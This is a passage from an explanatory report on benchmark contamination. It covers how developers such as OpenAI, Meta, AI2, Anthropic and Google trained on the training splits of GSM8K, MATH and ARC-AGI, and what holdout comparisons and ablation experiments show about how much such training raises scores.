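The familiarity gain can be much larger than the memorisation gain. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were rewritten versions of questions from half of MuSR, the benchmark of reasoning about stories. They compared each model with one fine-tuned on ordinary examples only. After ten passes, the gains in percentage points over the clean model were:

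| Model | Gain on the half used for training | Gain on the other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

A developer with only a holdout would have found roughly the difference in the last column and missed the rest. The benefit is somewhat smaller than the Olmo 3 figures suggest, because part of the gap came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

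Familiarity gains are sometimes smaller. Bordt and colleagues compared a heavily contaminated model, which got over 97% of its training questions right, with a clean one. On 10,000 questions that neither had trained on, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The models were small and may have been unable to learn anything general from the questions.

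### Leaks

A developer can hold a problem back from its own copy of the split while the model still meets it on a web page. Suppose that this happens with probability *w* for every problem, whichever group it is in. Let *q* = 1 − e^(−*m*) be the chance that the sampler draws a used problem at least once. Then:

- the model has seen a held-back problem with probability *w*
- it has seen a used problem with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)
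- the difference is *q*(1 − *w*).

Leaks shrink the difference between the shares of used and held-back problems that the model has seen, from *q* to *q*(1 − *w*). With *m* = 2 and *w* = 0.3, the model has seen 91% of the used problems and 30% of the held-back ones. If having seen a problem adds 4 points to the accuracy on it, Δ is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 without leaks. When *w* reaches 1, the model has seen every problem in both groups.

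A developer that knew *w* could correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − *w*, but this assumes that one encounter has the same effect as several. If further encounters add to the effect, a gap may remain even at *w* = 1. Bordt and colleagues similarly note that where the web text already contained a question, their experiment measured the effect of the copies they added, not the effect of having seen the question at all.

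For GPT-4, leaks were probably a smaller problem with GSM8K than with MATH. The GSM8K problems were new when OpenAI published them, which was after the cutoff for most of GPT-4's training data. Competition problems like those in MATH, however, often circulate on the web independently of any benchmark.

Leaks can also come from inside the split. If a held-back problem has a near-copy among the used ones, the model has effectively practised it. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used, so they filtered aggressively, removing 7,386 of 16,113 questions from PiQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, and 4,423 of 14,042 from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some of these were probably not true duplicates, but a lighter filter would have missed some real ones. Grouping similar problems first and then holding back whole groups wastes fewer questions.

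### Rewritten and synthetic copies

Rewritten copies are harder to find. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain in the training data after a developer removes the original questions. Spiesberger and colleagues applied GPT-4's 50-character rule to pairs that each contained a test question and a reworded version of it from Olmo 3's training data. The rule removed 6.5% of the pairs for Codeforces and 0.3% for MBPP, so a developer can't rely on it to remove held-back problems from the web data.

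The effect on the comparison depends on which problems the copies come from:

- **Copies of held-back problems** are leaks. They raise *w* and make the two groups more alike. This can happen if a developer generates variations from the whole split before choosing the holdout, or uses a teacher model that has itself trained on the whole split.
- **Copies of used problems** don't expose the held-back ones directly, but they can make the model more familiar with the task. That raises the scores of both groups and leaves Δ small.

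In the MBPP experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues, fine-tuning on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other, so memorisation accounts for most of the gain from exact copies. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the trained half (the 9 in the first section's table) and 7.2 on the other. Rewriting thus reduced the gap between the halves from about 14 points to 1.5 and tripled the gain on untrained problems. Each half had only about 210 problems, so these figures are imprecise, but a small Δ clearly doesn't mean that the training had little effect on the score.

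### What an outsider loses without the list

An outsider can't separate the used problems from the held-back ones. The best available comparison is between the whole training split and questions that the model has not trained on, such as a clean test split. If having seen a problem adds *r* points to the accuracy on it, the expected difference is

P(seen) × *r* = (1 − *h*)(1 − e^(−*m*)) × *r*.

The problems that the model never saw dilute the average. For *r* = 10 points and *h* = 0.2, with no leaks, the expected differences are:

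| Who makes the comparison | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that recorded every draw | 10 | 10 |
| Developer with only the list of held-back problems | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Outsider with no list | 3.1 | 6.9 |

At *h* = 0.2, the difference an outsider measures without the list is only a fifth smaller than the one they would measure with it. If the developer had held back 90% of the split, it would be nine tenths smaller. The outsider doesn't know how much was held back, and so can't work back from the diluted difference to *r*. A gap of 3.1 points could mean that the model saw 31% of the problems and gained 10 points on each, or that it saw 69% and gained 4.5. The comparison also relies on the two splits being equally difficult. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and accuracy near 80%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. A later section covers how well tests of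 a model's behaviour can identify the texts it trained on.

The missing list also affects few-shot prompts, since evaluators usually take the solved examples from the training split. If an evaluator picks five at random, the chance that the model trained on at least one of them is 1 − (1 − P(seen))⁵. That is about 85% when the model has seen 31% of the split, and 99.7% when it has seen 69%. The examples are meant to introduce the task, but the model may have already trained on some of them and their solutions. The developer can avoid this by using held-back problems in the prompt. An outsider can write five new examples instead, but this doesn't remove what the model has already learned about the task.

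## Which other developers have trained on benchmark splits, and which have declined?

Training on benchmark splits is common. Google did it before OpenAI, and AI2, Hugging Face and Anthropic have done it since. OpenAI did it again with the version of o3 it presented in December 2024. Meta, DeepSeek and Google each tried training on such data and then decided against it, but each decision covered only one model family or one benchmark.

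### Pre-training

Google's T5 (2019) is an early example. Google pre-trained it on web text mixed with the training splits of the benchmarks it planned to report, which covered question answering, translation, summarisation and other tasks, and then fine-tuned it on each task. The final scores were about the same as with web text alone, but the mixture let the researchers follow the benchmark scores during pre-training. Google pre-trained version 1.1 only on web text, so unlike the original, it needs fine-tuning before it can do these tasks.

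For GLM-130B (2022), Tsinghua University drew 5% of the pre-training tokens from existing datasets rewritten as prompts and answers. The developers wanted to improve the model on tasks for which it had no examples, and they kept the share small to protect its general ability to write text. They advised users not to run zero-shot or few-shot tests on those datasets. This advice is easier to follow than OpenAI's advice about GPT-4 because readers know which scores to ignore.

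Meta included GSM8K's training split in the pre-training data for Galactica, its 2022 model for scientific text, four months before OpenAI disclosed doing the same for GPT-4. The split was one of several sources of worked solutions that taught the model to write out its reasoning. Meta argued that mixing task prompts into pre-training helps smaller models with the targeted tasks, and is less likely than later instruction tuning to make them worse at other tasks.

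More recent open training recipes tend to add benchmark training data near the end of pre-training, when it has more influence. AI2 did this with GSM8K for OLMo 2. Hugging Face used an expanded version of GSM8K's training split in the last phase of training SmolLM2 (2025), on the grounds that such data had become common.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers also use training splits after pre-training. For Tülu 3 (2024), AI2 ran reinforcement learning on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. AI2 did the same for OLMo 2, which was trained on GSM8K problems at two stages.

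Alibaba used problems from both splits to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math (2024). NVIDIA used the splits' known answers to decide which of several responses Nemotron-4 340B (2024) should learn to prefer.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts instead of the published solutions, so it has less opportunity to memorise the solutions' wording. But it still gets plenty of practice with the task, and the reward depends on giving the answer in a form the grading program accepts.

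In DeepSeekMath (2024), DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, then labelled those two benchmarks "in-domain" and all the others "out-of-domain" in its results. The in-domain label is easy to add, and readers who see it know not to treat the scores as few-shot transfer.

### Datasets derived from a training split

A developer can also train on a benchmark's training split indirectly, by using a public dataset that someone else made from it. Two such datasets come from GSM8K and MATH:

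- **MetaMathQA** (2023) has about 395,000 examples. Its makers had GPT-3.5 reword the training problems, write further solutions, and turn some problems around so that the answer is given and one of the original numbers is missing.
- **OpenMathInstruct-1** (2024), from NVIDIA, has 1.8 million solutions. NVIDIA kept the original problems and had Mixtral, an open model, solve each one many times with the help of Python code.

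The two training splits together have 14,973 problems. MetaMathQA has about 26 examples for each original problem. OpenMathInstruct-1 has about 120 solutions for each, so even one pass through it trains a model on the average problem about 120 times, each time with a different solution.

OLMo 2's mid-training data contained far more material derived from GSM8K than material from the original training split. AI2 included 2.74 million tokens from the split, about 84 million based on MetaMathQA, and about 6.5 billion based on TinyGSM, the synthetic grade-school problems from the first section. Removing the split would have left nearly all of the related material in place.

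Developers often combine several public collections, which may include MetaMathQA or a similar dataset. A developer can therefore train on versions of GSM8K without choosing to, and may describe the data only as "synthetic mathematics".

### Meta's trial with Llama 3

Meta tested the practice on Llama 3 before deciding against it. Citing OpenAI's precedent, it annealed pre-trained models on the GSM8K and MATH training splits and measured the change on what it called the validation sets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports gains of 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH for the 8-billion-parameter model, and negligible gains for the 405-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

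Meta concluded that its largest model could reason well enough without training examples from the benchmark. It kept benchmark training sets out of the released models' annealing data, partly to test how well the models would generalise to unfamiliar domains.

The result is relevant to GPT-4 because Meta judged the 405-billion-parameter model to be about as good as GPT-4 on many tasks. If GPT-4 responded to the training split in the same way, its GSM8K score would have been nearly as high without it. But Llama 3's pre-training data ran to the end of 2023, two years after OpenAI published GSM8K, and a quarter of its tokens were mathematics and reasoning. The large model may have gained nothing from the split because it had already trained on similar problems. Most of GPT-4's data predated GSM8K, so the split may have been more useful to it. The large Llama model may also have had little room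 to improve on GSM8K because it was already strong, although this explanation is less convincing for MATH, which is harder.

The small model's gain is also hard to generalise from, because Meta did not disclose how many passes the model made through the splits. When Meta used annealing to assess other small datasets, it gave the new data 30% of a 40-billion-token run. With those settings, a model would go through GSM8K's 2.74 million tokens about 4,400 times. Meta may have used far fewer passes for GSM8K and MATH, but without the number, its trial can't be compared with OLMo 2's one to four passes.

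Meta's exclusion applied to the annealing data, so copies of the training problems could still have appeared in the ordinary web text, which made up much of the pre-training data.

### DeepSeek and Google

For DeepSeek LLM (2024), DeepSeek tried adding 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The questions had the same format as the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported but didn't come from their training splits. Adding them raised the model's score on MMLU from 49.4% to 60.9%, and its score on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, from 47.0% to 71.3%.

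DeepSeek also tested the model on questions without answer options. The extra training had greatly improved its multiple-choice scores, but its score on TriviaQA, an English trivia benchmark, stayed at 57.9%, and its score on a Chinese equivalent fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. DeepSeek regarded the multiple-choice gains as overfitting to benchmarks, so it left the data out of both pre-training and fine-tuning.

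This trial is more informative than Meta's about what the model learned, because it included tasks in another format. The company did not always exclude benchmark-related training data, though. DeepSeekMath, which came out a month later, was trained on questions related to GSM8K and MATH.

After Google gave its largest Gemini model the hundred extra training steps described in the second section, the model scored 8.2 points above its official result on HellaSwag. The mid-sized model, Gemini Pro, gained 4.9 points, from 84.7% to 89.6%. The prompts also differed, so the training may not account for the whole difference. Google took the results as a sign that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on what is in the pre-training data, and its headline figures came from models without the extra steps.

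### How o3-preview trained on ARC-AGI-1

The best-known dispute over a training split concerns ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another.

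The 1,000 tasks fall into four sets:

- 400 public training tasks;
- 400 public evaluation tasks, which are somewhat harder;
- 100 semi-private tasks, for testing commercial models that run on their developers' own servers;
- 100 private tasks, for competition entries that run offline.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, to test an unreleased version of o3, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

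| Setting | Attempts sampled per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| High compute (about 172 times as much) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Earlier language models had scored far lower, including GPT-4o, which got 5% the same year. ARC Prize called the new model's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but noted that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set and had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much the ARC data had contributed.

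OpenAI's account resembled its disclosure about GPT-4. An employee said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that OpenAI used the same general model for all its o3 evaluations, without further fine-tuning the final version for ARC. This rules out a final training phase devoted to ARC, but it doesn't show whether the tasks were used in pre-training or reinforcement learning, or how many times the model trained on them.

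Three quarters of the 400 tasks is 300, which leaves 100 as a partial holdout. With so few tasks and an accuracy around 90%, comparing the two groups would have had a standard error of about 3.5 points. Memorisation also matters little here, since the semi-private tasks have different rules. The useful thing to learn from 300 ARC tasks is how a grid looks as a list of numbers and which kinds of rule the makers tend to use. The holdout can't measure this task familiarity.

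### The dispute over the training

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in humans and machines, raised the main objection the day after the announcement. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she argued that ARC was interesting because it was meant to be solved with little or no training on ARC itself, with only basic notions such as objects, shapes and symmetry, and with only a few demonstrations of each new task. Ideally, the solver would also use little computation. Training on 300 ARC tasks and sampling up to 1,024 attempts per task went against the expectations about training and computation.

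Mitchell applied the same criticism to the winners of the 2024 ARC competition, who had trained on enlarged versions of the training set. The concern was that a system can perform well without having learned the intended concept. For example, DeepMind's program for the video game Breakout played very well until other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Mitchell suggested testing o3 on variations of the tasks and on the same concepts in other settings, and asked whether it would have done as well without the ARC training.

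Chollet responded to the general criticism by saying that the public training set is meant to be trained on. The benchmark's documentation supports this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the training tasks as a way to demonstrate the format and let solvers learn the basic notions they need. Chollet also said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks to improve the score.

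The reply shows that OpenAI followed the rules, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's question about what the score measures. A person can solve most ARC tasks after seeing the format for the first time. If o3-preview needed 300 practice tasks to do the same, its score is still impressive but is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems. If it didn't need them, the objection about training is weak. Only testing a version of the model trained without the ARC data could have shown whether it needed them.

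The training also affects which systems can fairly be compared with o3-preview. OpenAI had disclosed no training on ARC for GPT-4o, so part of the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3-preview's 75.7% may reflect that training. The competition entries, the best of which scored 53.5% on the private set in 2024, are closer to o3-preview in this respect because they had also trained on ARC tasks. However, they took a different test and had to run offline within strict limits on time and computing power.

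The scores on the public evaluation tasks are only weak evidence of exposure to those tasks. They were 7.1 points higher than the semi-private score at low compute and 4 points higher at high compute, but the semi-private set has only 100 tasks. The standard errors of the two differences are about 4.7 and 3.6 points, so chance alone could explain both. The sets may also differ in difficulty.

### Two versions of the 75%

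ARC Prize's December post said OpenAI had disclosed training on 75% of the public training set. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset".

Taken literally, the later wording would mean much more exposure. Three quarters of the 800 public tasks is 600, so at least 200 would have to come from the public evaluation set, and the model would have trained on many of the questions behind its 82.8% and 91.5% scores. Three quarters of all 1,000 tasks would be 750 of the 800 public tasks if no hidden tasks were included.

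The later wording is probably a loose summary, because the December post is more specific and closer to the disclosure, and Mitchell also gave the number as 300 out of 400. Neither wording implies that o3-preview had trained on the semi-private tasks, so the 75.7% and 87.5% scores don't depend on which wording is right.

### Why the released o3 doesn't settle the question

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. The model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven unanswered tasks as wrong, and would have been at most 60% if the model had answered them.

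It is tempting to attribute the drop from 75.7% to 53% to the missing ARC data. But ARC Prize listed several other differences:

- The released o3 was a different model.
- It could process images, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It had less computing power available at test time.
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses.

More computing power can raise a score substantially without any change in training. It raised o3-preview's score by 11.8 points, and moving from the low to the medium setting raised the released o3's score by 12. The high setting might have allowed a closer comparison, but the released o3 completed only 37 of the 100 tasks at that setting. It got 82% of those right, which ARC Prize declined to treat as a score because the tasks that finish first tend to be easier.

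ARC Prize thought the released o3 had probably been exposed to ARC indirectly, since the public tasks and discussions of them are all over the web. The comparison is therefore between two different models with different computing budgets, one with direct exposure and the other with an unknown amount of indirect exposure, so it can't reliably measure the effect of training on the 300 tasks.

### Anthropic's use of the public ARC tasks

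Anthropic has also trained on ARC-AGI-1, and went further than OpenAI, which said it used 75% of the training set. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) at first reported training only on the public training set. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, Anthropic said it had combined the public training and test sets, reshuffled them and made a new split.

Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set, which overlapped with the pool of tasks it had used for training. The new chart showed ARC Prize's results on the semi-private set, which Anthropic had not trained on. The episode supports having a hidden test set, because without one there would have been no valid score after the reshuffling unless Anthropic had kept some of the public tasks aside.

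Anthropic reported that it also trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize tested both models on ARC-AGI-1 and on ARC-AGI-2, which it introduced in 2025 as a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

| Model | Disclosed ARC training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 public training set | 75.7% | not tested |
| o3, medium setting | none directly | 53% | 2.9% |
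| Claude Opus 4.5 | reshuffled public tasks from ARC-AGI-1 | 80.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | public ARC-AGI-1 dataset | 94.0% | 69.2% |

Anthropic stated that neither Claude model was trained specifically for ARC-AGI-2. But according to Chollet and colleagues, ARC-AGI-2's 400 public training tasks come from ARC-AGI-1. Training on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks therefore includes much or all of ARC-AGI-2's training split, so the ARC-AGI-2 scores are not strictly few-shot transfer.

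Even so, the exposure is unlikely to explain most of the progress between the two Claude models. Both trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, yet Opus 4.6 scored nearly 32 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic may have used the tasks more heavily for Opus 4.6, but general improvements in reasoning are at least as plausible an explanation.

### ARC data in other frontier models

ARC Prize later concluded that exposure to ARC had become widespread. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the numbers ARC's files use for those colours. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, so the model must have learned which number stands for which colour during training.

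Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model. They could not tell whether the developer had included it deliberately, or how much the data had raised the score. A model could learn the colour code from training on thousands of tasks, or just from web pages and program code that discuss the benchmark.

ARC Prize's next paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could prepare a model for the hidden tasks without ever seeing them:

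1. Ask a model to invent new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it try to solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

If a model had trained on millions of tasks, few of the rules in the hidden set would be entirely new to it, so it would need much less of the on-the-spot adaptation the benchmark was meant to test. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or design, but the only direct evidence it gives is the colour code.

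Competitors have openly used synthetic ARC tasks. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model that relied heavily on them, along with further training on each test task. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. Public tools also make it easy to produce more examples from the original training split. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used two collections of programs that generate new grids for the 400 training tasks. One collection comes with about 250 ready-made pairs per task, or roughly 100,000 in all. These programs could spread material derived from ARC's training split, as MetaMathQA does with GSM8K's, but their existence doesn't show that any particular developer used them.

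Beger and colleagues consider it likely that most frontier models have trained on ARC tasks. They tested whether five models could use a task's rule in several ways, such as writing it as a program or repairing a faulty example. The models passed all the checks on 21% to 58% of the public training tasks, but on only 1% to 8% of 50 new tasks the researchers made by hand. Training on the public tasks may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks were also harder than ARC-AGI-1 by the researchers' own estimate, so the drop doesn't measure how much that training helped.

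ARC Prize advises benchmark makers to ensure that hidden tasks differ in kind from the published examples. Its new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the earlier grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. Frontier models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model reached 30.2% in July, compared with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder reported that the previous record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. Familiarity with the older format may explain some of the gap between the benchmarks, but the games also require a model to explore, plan and discover the goal for itself, which the grid puzzles did not.

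## How much does the training raise scores, and does the gain carry over?

Developers who train on a benchmark's training split rarely publish how many points it added. Researchers have measured the effect on smaller open models by adding benchmark data to the training and retesting. In the largest such experiment described below, adding only training sets changed scores by between -24 and +41 percentage points. The biggest gains seem to come mainly from learning how to answer a type of question. They carry over to other tests of that type, but often not much further.

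### Four things a model can learn from a training split

A clean test split has no questions that the model trained on, so any gain must come from something the training and test splits share. In GSM8K, they share at least four things.

The simplest thing a model can learn from a training split is the answer format. A common grading program for GSM8K takes the last number in the response as the answer. If a model solves the baker problem correctly but then adds that the baker made 48 rolls, it gets no credit. Training on thousands of solutions that end with the answer prevents such mistakes. This gain should be largest in models that start near zero or near chance, and a few solved examples in the prompt should provide much of the same benefit. It should carry over to any test with the same format, whatever the subject. By 2024, learning the format probably mattered little for GSM8K. Zhang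 and colleagues had people manually identify badly formatted answers from several models, and their findings hardly changed.

Solution style is the habit of writing one short calculation per line. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues got about four times the accuracy when they trained a model on full solutions instead of bare answers, so the habit can help a lot if a model lacks it. It should help with any problem that breaks down into short steps. Current models have usually learned it already from other training, so they have less to gain.

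The training split also covers a narrow range of problems. GSM8K needs only the four basic operations, and nearly all its answers are positive whole numbers. A model may learn that a fractional result means it made a mistake, or that it has to use every number in the question. These shortcuts work on the test split, but using every number gives a wrong answer if the baker problem also mentions that the shop opened 9 years ago.

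Finally, the model may get better at a more general skill, such as keeping track of quantities or working out what "the rest" refers to. This should help with physics and bookkeeping problems as well as problems about rolls and bags.

The four explanations predict different results on other tests:

| What the model learned | More questions like GSM8K's | The same questions with an unneeded number | Physics questions with a written explanation as the answer |
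|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | better | better | no change |
| Solution style | better | better | probably better |
| Habits that fit a narrow range of problems | better | no change or worse | no change |
| General skill | better | better | better |

All four raise the score on the test split, so that score can't separate them. An evaluator has to change the test and see how much of the gain remains.

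### Adding the training sets of 2023's benchmarks

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, took four open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on benchmark data. They used four settings, each with more exposure than the one before:

1. the auxiliary training set that comes with MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge;
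2. the training sets of all the other benchmarks in the study as well;
3. the same training sets, presented with the task descriptions and solved examples used in testing;
4. the test sets too.

The scores on MMLU and GSM8K, in per cent, were:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | 1. MMLU training set | 2. All training sets | 3. With test prompts | 4. With test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | MMLU | 24.0 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 36.2 | 52.3 |
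| | GSM8K | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| phi-1.5 1.3B | MMLU | 42.9 | 46.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 | 75.1 |
| | GSM8K | 28.5 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | MMLU | 26.5 | 43.1 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 87.3 |
| | GSM8K | 3.3 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 43.0 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 56.0 | 96.3 |
| | GSM8K | 13.0 | 2.4 | 23.9 | 30.2 | 37.6 |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. GPT-Neo and OpenLLaMA started at that level and gained 12 and 17 points from training on MMLU's auxiliary training set. The other two models started around 43% and gained 3 and 9 points. This is consistent with the weaker models partly learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The auxiliary set collects questions from other benchmarks, such as ARC's science questions and RACE's English reading tests, so it can't have taught the models much of the law or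 history in MMLU.

A Chinese reading test called C3 gives stronger evidence for the same explanation. The four models' pre-training data contained very littleChinese. Yet Llama 2's score on C3 rose from 37.7% to 78.1% after training on MMLU's auxiliary set alone, which is in English. Training on all the training sets, including C3's own, gave 78.3%. Zhou and colleagues present such gains as spurious improvements caused by leaked training sets, but C3's training set can hardly have added anything here. Llama 2 probably got better at comparing a passage with a list of options, which helps in both languages, rather than learning more Chinese.

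Setting 3 shows the effect of presentation more directly, because it adds the test prompts to setting 2 but no new problems. Llama 2 gained another 6.3 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on MMLU, but it dropped from 80.0% to 76.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

A training split can also be in the data without raising the score. In setting 2, phi-1.5's GSM8K score fell from 28.5% to 14.9%, even though the data included GSM8K's training problems. The score fell further, to 10.2%, when the model trained only on the multiple-choice questions. Those questions probably made the model less likely to write out solutions, and the GSM8K problems only partly reversed this.

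### What happened to unrelated tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested three of the models on tasks that none of the training sets covered. The models had trained on all the training sets, with no ordinary text mixed in. Llama 2's results were:

| Task | Before | After the training sets | Instruction tuning only | Training sets, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 68.2 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 53.6 |
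| XSum (summarising, scored by overlap with a reference) | 8.67 | 0.25 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| HumanEval (programming, best of ten attempts) | 26.8 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 20.7 |

The summarising score fell almost to zero, but a round of ordinary instruction tuning brought it back nearly to normal. Thousands of short answers had taught the model to respond briefly, and instruction tuning undid that, so the model had probably kept its ability to summarise. The programming score recovered only partly, so the model may have lost some of its ability to program.

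These losses are weak evidence about a model like GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues trained on benchmark data alone, whereas OpenAI mixed a tiny fraction of it into ordinary pre-training, where the other text helps the model keep its other abilities. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the resources to test this case and that it might give different results. Their gains call for the same caution, because their experiment is closer to tuning on many benchmarks at once than to a training mix that happens to include GSM8K.

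### Targeted data during annealing

An experiment from Marin, an open project that builds language models in public, comes closer to current practice. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* (2025) compares several mixes for annealing the same partly trained model, which had 8 billion parameters. Most runs used 50 billion tokens. The control used only DCLM, a filtered web collection. The other mixes replaced part of it with one or both of these:

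- **Targeted text.** Marin selected web pages relevant to MMLU's science subjects. In some mixes it also rewrote them as questions and answers.
- **FLAN.** This is a general collection of tasks written as instructions, from Google.

None of the targeted text came from a benchmark's training split, so the experiment measures the effect of similar data. The two best mixes had 30% targeted text, all or half of it in question-and-answer form. They scored about 2 points above the control on MMLU's science questions. The mixes with FLAN did worse on average than those without it, so relevant science text helped more on the targeted questions than general practice at following instructions.

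Rewriting the pages seems to have mattered as much as choosing them. Marin estimated that text in question-and-answer form gave about the same result as 2.6 times as much targeted text in its original form. This again suggests that format contributes to the gain, although rewriting may also have removed irrelevant material.

For unrelated material, Marin measured how well each model predicted several collections of ordinary text. The FLAN mix did best on three of them, including one of Wikipedia articles, but the control did best on a collection of English web pages, and FLAN also did less well on scientific papers. A data source can therefore help with one kind of material but not another, which a single average would hide. The 2-point gain is much smaller than most gains in the 2023 experiment, probably because the model was stronger to begin with and most of its annealing data was still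 ordinary web text.

### How copies of the test set differ

Training on the test questions themselves can raise scores much more. With the test sets included, Llama 2 reached 96.3% on MMLU in the 2023 experiment, 40 points more than with the training sets and test prompts alone. On GSM8K, the test set added only 7 points. A GSM8K answer usually requires several lines of correct working, which are harder to recall than the single letter of a multiple-choice answer.

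The more important difference is whether the gain carries over to altered problems. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then tested them on the original problems and two altered versions. The first version reworded the problems but kept the numbers, while the second changed only the numbers and therefore the correct answers. The most contaminated models were close to perfect on the original problems. On both altered versions, accuracy was no higher than 0.04% at any level of contamination, the same as for clean models.

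The models had only 34 to 344 million parameters. A clean model of that size solves almost no competition problems, so it may be too weak to learn anything general from the test set. A larger model might do better on the altered problems after the same training. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score nearly perfectly without any measurable ability to solve the problems.

Other results confirm that the models were reciting. Raising the sampling temperature adds randomness, so a model occasionally picks a less likely word. At a temperature of 1, the usual maximum, accuracy fell by a factor of about 2 in models with little or no contamination and by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. One wrong word can make a model lose its place in a memorised solution, whereas a model that is working the problem out may recover. Accuracy was also lower for longer solutions because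 they have more places to go wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on MATH's training split, which allows a direct comparison between exposure to the training split and exposure to the test set. In models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, the fine-tuning reduced the prediction error on the test solutions. With more copies, it increased the error. On problems with changed numbers, however, it reduced the error in 14 of 17 conditions, including some with contaminated models. The fine-tuning made the models more familiar with competition mathematics in general, but it also made them forget memorised test solutions. In the contaminated models the forgetting had the larger effect, so their score on the original test got worse.

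This also means that the effects of a training split and of contamination don't simply add up. If a model's test score falls after fine-tuning on the training split, the earlier score may have depended on recall, and the training data isn't necessarily bad.

### New questions: GSM1k

Held-out tests can use new questions from a known benchmark, a new benchmark of a known kind, or a new kind of task, each further from the training data than the last. GSM1k, the set of 1,205 new grade-school problems, tests the smallest change.

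The comparison depends on the new problems being as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched them in several steps:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a given number of solution steps. The mix of step counts followed GSM8K's.
2. Other people checked the problem and solved it without seeing the answer. If they got a different result, it was thrown out. Together with a final quality review, this reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375.
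3. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets. If a model scores clearly lower on GSM1k, harder problems are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

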